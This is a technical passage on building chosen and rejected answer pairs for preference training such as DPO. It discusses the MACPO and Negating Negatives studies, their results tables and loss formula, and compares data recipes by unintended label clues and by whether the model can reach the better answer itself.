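When a model is already honest, its ordinary answers make poor examples of dishonesty. If the model and the source of the chosen answers are both honest 99 percent of the time, rejecting the model's ordinary answers gives no push toward honesty. Rejecting answers from a copy of the model that is honest only 10 percent of the time gives a push of 0.89, the difference between the two honesty rates. The copy should otherwise write much like the original.

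*MACPO* (Lyu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) built rejected answers this way to study how weaker models can align a stronger one. The student was Llama 2 70B, and its teachers were three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained a second set of teachers on bad behaviour, then trained a copy of the student on those teachers' answers. For the email about a late assignment, the misbehaving copy might write "Just say you were busy", while an ordinary teacher would suggest an apology and a new deadline. The student learned to prefer the ordinary teacher's answer. When there were several teachers, it trained toward the answer to which it assigned the highest probability.

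A separate reward model scored the results for helpfulness and harmlessness. The average score over three datasets was 49.4 after SFT on the teachers' answers, 59.5 after one round of this training and 67.9 after three. SPIN scored 51.6 after its first round and 46.0 after its second.

The teachers write the chosen answers and a copy of the student writes the rejected ones, so an answer's author still predicts its label. Lyu and colleagues tried two variants that remove this clue. Both did worse than the full method, even though their contrast between chosen and rejected answers was cleaner. In the first variant, bad versions of the teachers wrote the rejected answers, and performance fell substantially. In the second, the student also wrote the chosen answers, and performance started to fall in the second round.

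This shows that removing the authorship clue isn't enough. Bad answers from the teachers may be too unlike anything the student would write, and the student's own good answers give it little new to learn. The results don't rule out harm from the clue, because each variant also changed the quality or familiarity of the answers, and a reward model may favor certain styles.

An aligned model would seldom write the misbehaving copy's answers itself. Because of the squeezing effect, rejecting such improbable answers mostly strengthens the model's existing habits. That would be a problem in a badly behaved model, but an aligned model's existing habit is usually to give the good answer. Lyu and colleagues started from base models, so they didn't test this case.

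### Harmful answers from elsewhere

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, reversed the usual roles by using the model's own answers as the preferred examples. They argue that people can identify harmful answers more reliably than good ones. In publicly available safety datasets, they found the preferred answers were often only slightly less harmful than the rejected ones. They therefore kept only the answers people had marked as worse, one for each of about 14,000 prompts.

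For the better side, Alpaca 7B answered each prompt eleven times, under varied instructions that included moral ones. In a pair of this kind, a dataset answer that explains how to shoplift might stand against eleven attempts by the model to answer responsibly. With the settings that Duan and colleagues used, the loss compares the average implicit reward of the eleven answers with that of the harmful one:

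$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{11}\sum_{i=1}^{11} \hat r(x, y_i) - \hat r(x, y_l)\Big)$$

Averaging limits the effect of any one bad answer among the eleven. The table shows scores from a reward model for harm, where lower is better, and GPT-4's estimate of how often each trained model beats the original.

| Training of Alpaca 7B | Harmfulness | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | |
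| DPO, human-preferred over human-rejected | −1.02 | 32% |
| DPO, own instructed answers over human-rejected | −2.97 | 52% |
| Full method | −4.27 | 62% |
| Full method without the instructions | 1.09 | 22% |
| Human-rejected answers only | −0.91 | 34% |

Replacing the human-preferred answers with the model's own instructed ones helped a lot, but it also raised the number of chosen answers per prompt from one to eleven. SFT on self-generated answers alone reached only −1.44 and cut the score on MMLU, the knowledge test, from 38.6 to 27.0, so the human-marked harmful answers seem to have contributed something that imitation didn't.

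Almost all of the effect disappeared without the instructions. The theory predicts part of this, since a model's ordinary samples cancel out on the first step whether they are chosen or rejected, leaving only the push away from the harmful answer. On later steps, the uninstructed answers keep the model near its starting point. Alpaca's ordinary answers to these prompts were often harmful, which would explain why training with them worked worse than training with no chosen answers.

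Authorship also reveals the label here, but this cue favors the model's own style. A model that learns it will mostly keep writing as before, which is a milder side effect than adopting another author's habits. Traces of the moral instructions could still carry over, and the trained model scored slightly lower than the original on the reward model's measure of helpfulness.

### Clean contrasts and reachable answers

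We can compare the recipes by whether anything other than the intended property predicts which answer is rejected, and by whether the model could have produced the better answer itself.

| Chosen over rejected | Unintended clue to the label | Source of the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model's best over its worst, by a judge | The judge's other tastes, such as length | The model, if it turns up in a few samples |
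| Stronger model's edit over the original | The editor's wording and additions | The editor |
| Model told to be good over model told to be bad | Leftover traces of the instructions | The model, if an instruction can bring it out |
| Model told to refuse over its plain answer | Any habit that the instruction induces | The model, if an instruction can bring it out |
| Teacher in character over student's plain answer | Every habit of the teacher | The teacher |
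| Weaker teacher over misbehaving copy | Differences between teacher and student | The teachers |
| Model's instructed answers over human-marked harmful ones | Differences between the model and the dataset | The model, if an instruction can bring it out |

Recipes in which the model writes both answers give the cleanest contrasts, but they can't use an answer that the model never produces. Suppose a model admits uncertainty in 1 percent of its answers and a judge always prefers the admission. If the model writes four answers per prompt, only 3.9 percent of prompts will produce both an admission and a confident guess. For the other prompts, the judge has to choose on some other basis. In principle, DPO at β = 0.1 can greatly amplify even a rare behaviour, but only if the training pairs include it.

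A model that admits uncertainty 99 percent of the time also produces a useful contrast on only 3.9 percent of prompts, in this case because bad answers are rare. Judged pairs from an aligned model may therefore mostly teach the judge's other preferences. Taking 64 samples per prompt would raise the share with a useful contrast to 47 percent. Discarding pairs with nearly equal scores would also help, if the judge's scores reflect the value in question.

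An instruction can make the rare answer common enough to use. If a system prompt raises the rate of admissions from 1 to 60 percent, the model itself can supply a good chosen answer for most pairs. It then learns to do without the instruction what it could already do when told. For honesty or harmlessness, that may be most of what developers want, since aligned models can usually follow an instruction to be honest.

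But a model's own samples can't supply knowledge it lacks. The self-rewarding model of Yuan and colleagues improved at most kinds of task but gained little in mathematics and logical reasoning. They suggest that their training mainly helps a model use what it already knows. A model that has never learned that two drugs interact dangerously won't write the warning in any of its 64 samples, and telling it to be careful is more likely to produce a vague caution. To teach that warning, developers need an outside editor or teacher, and then they have to keep that editor's or teacher's other habits out of the pairs.
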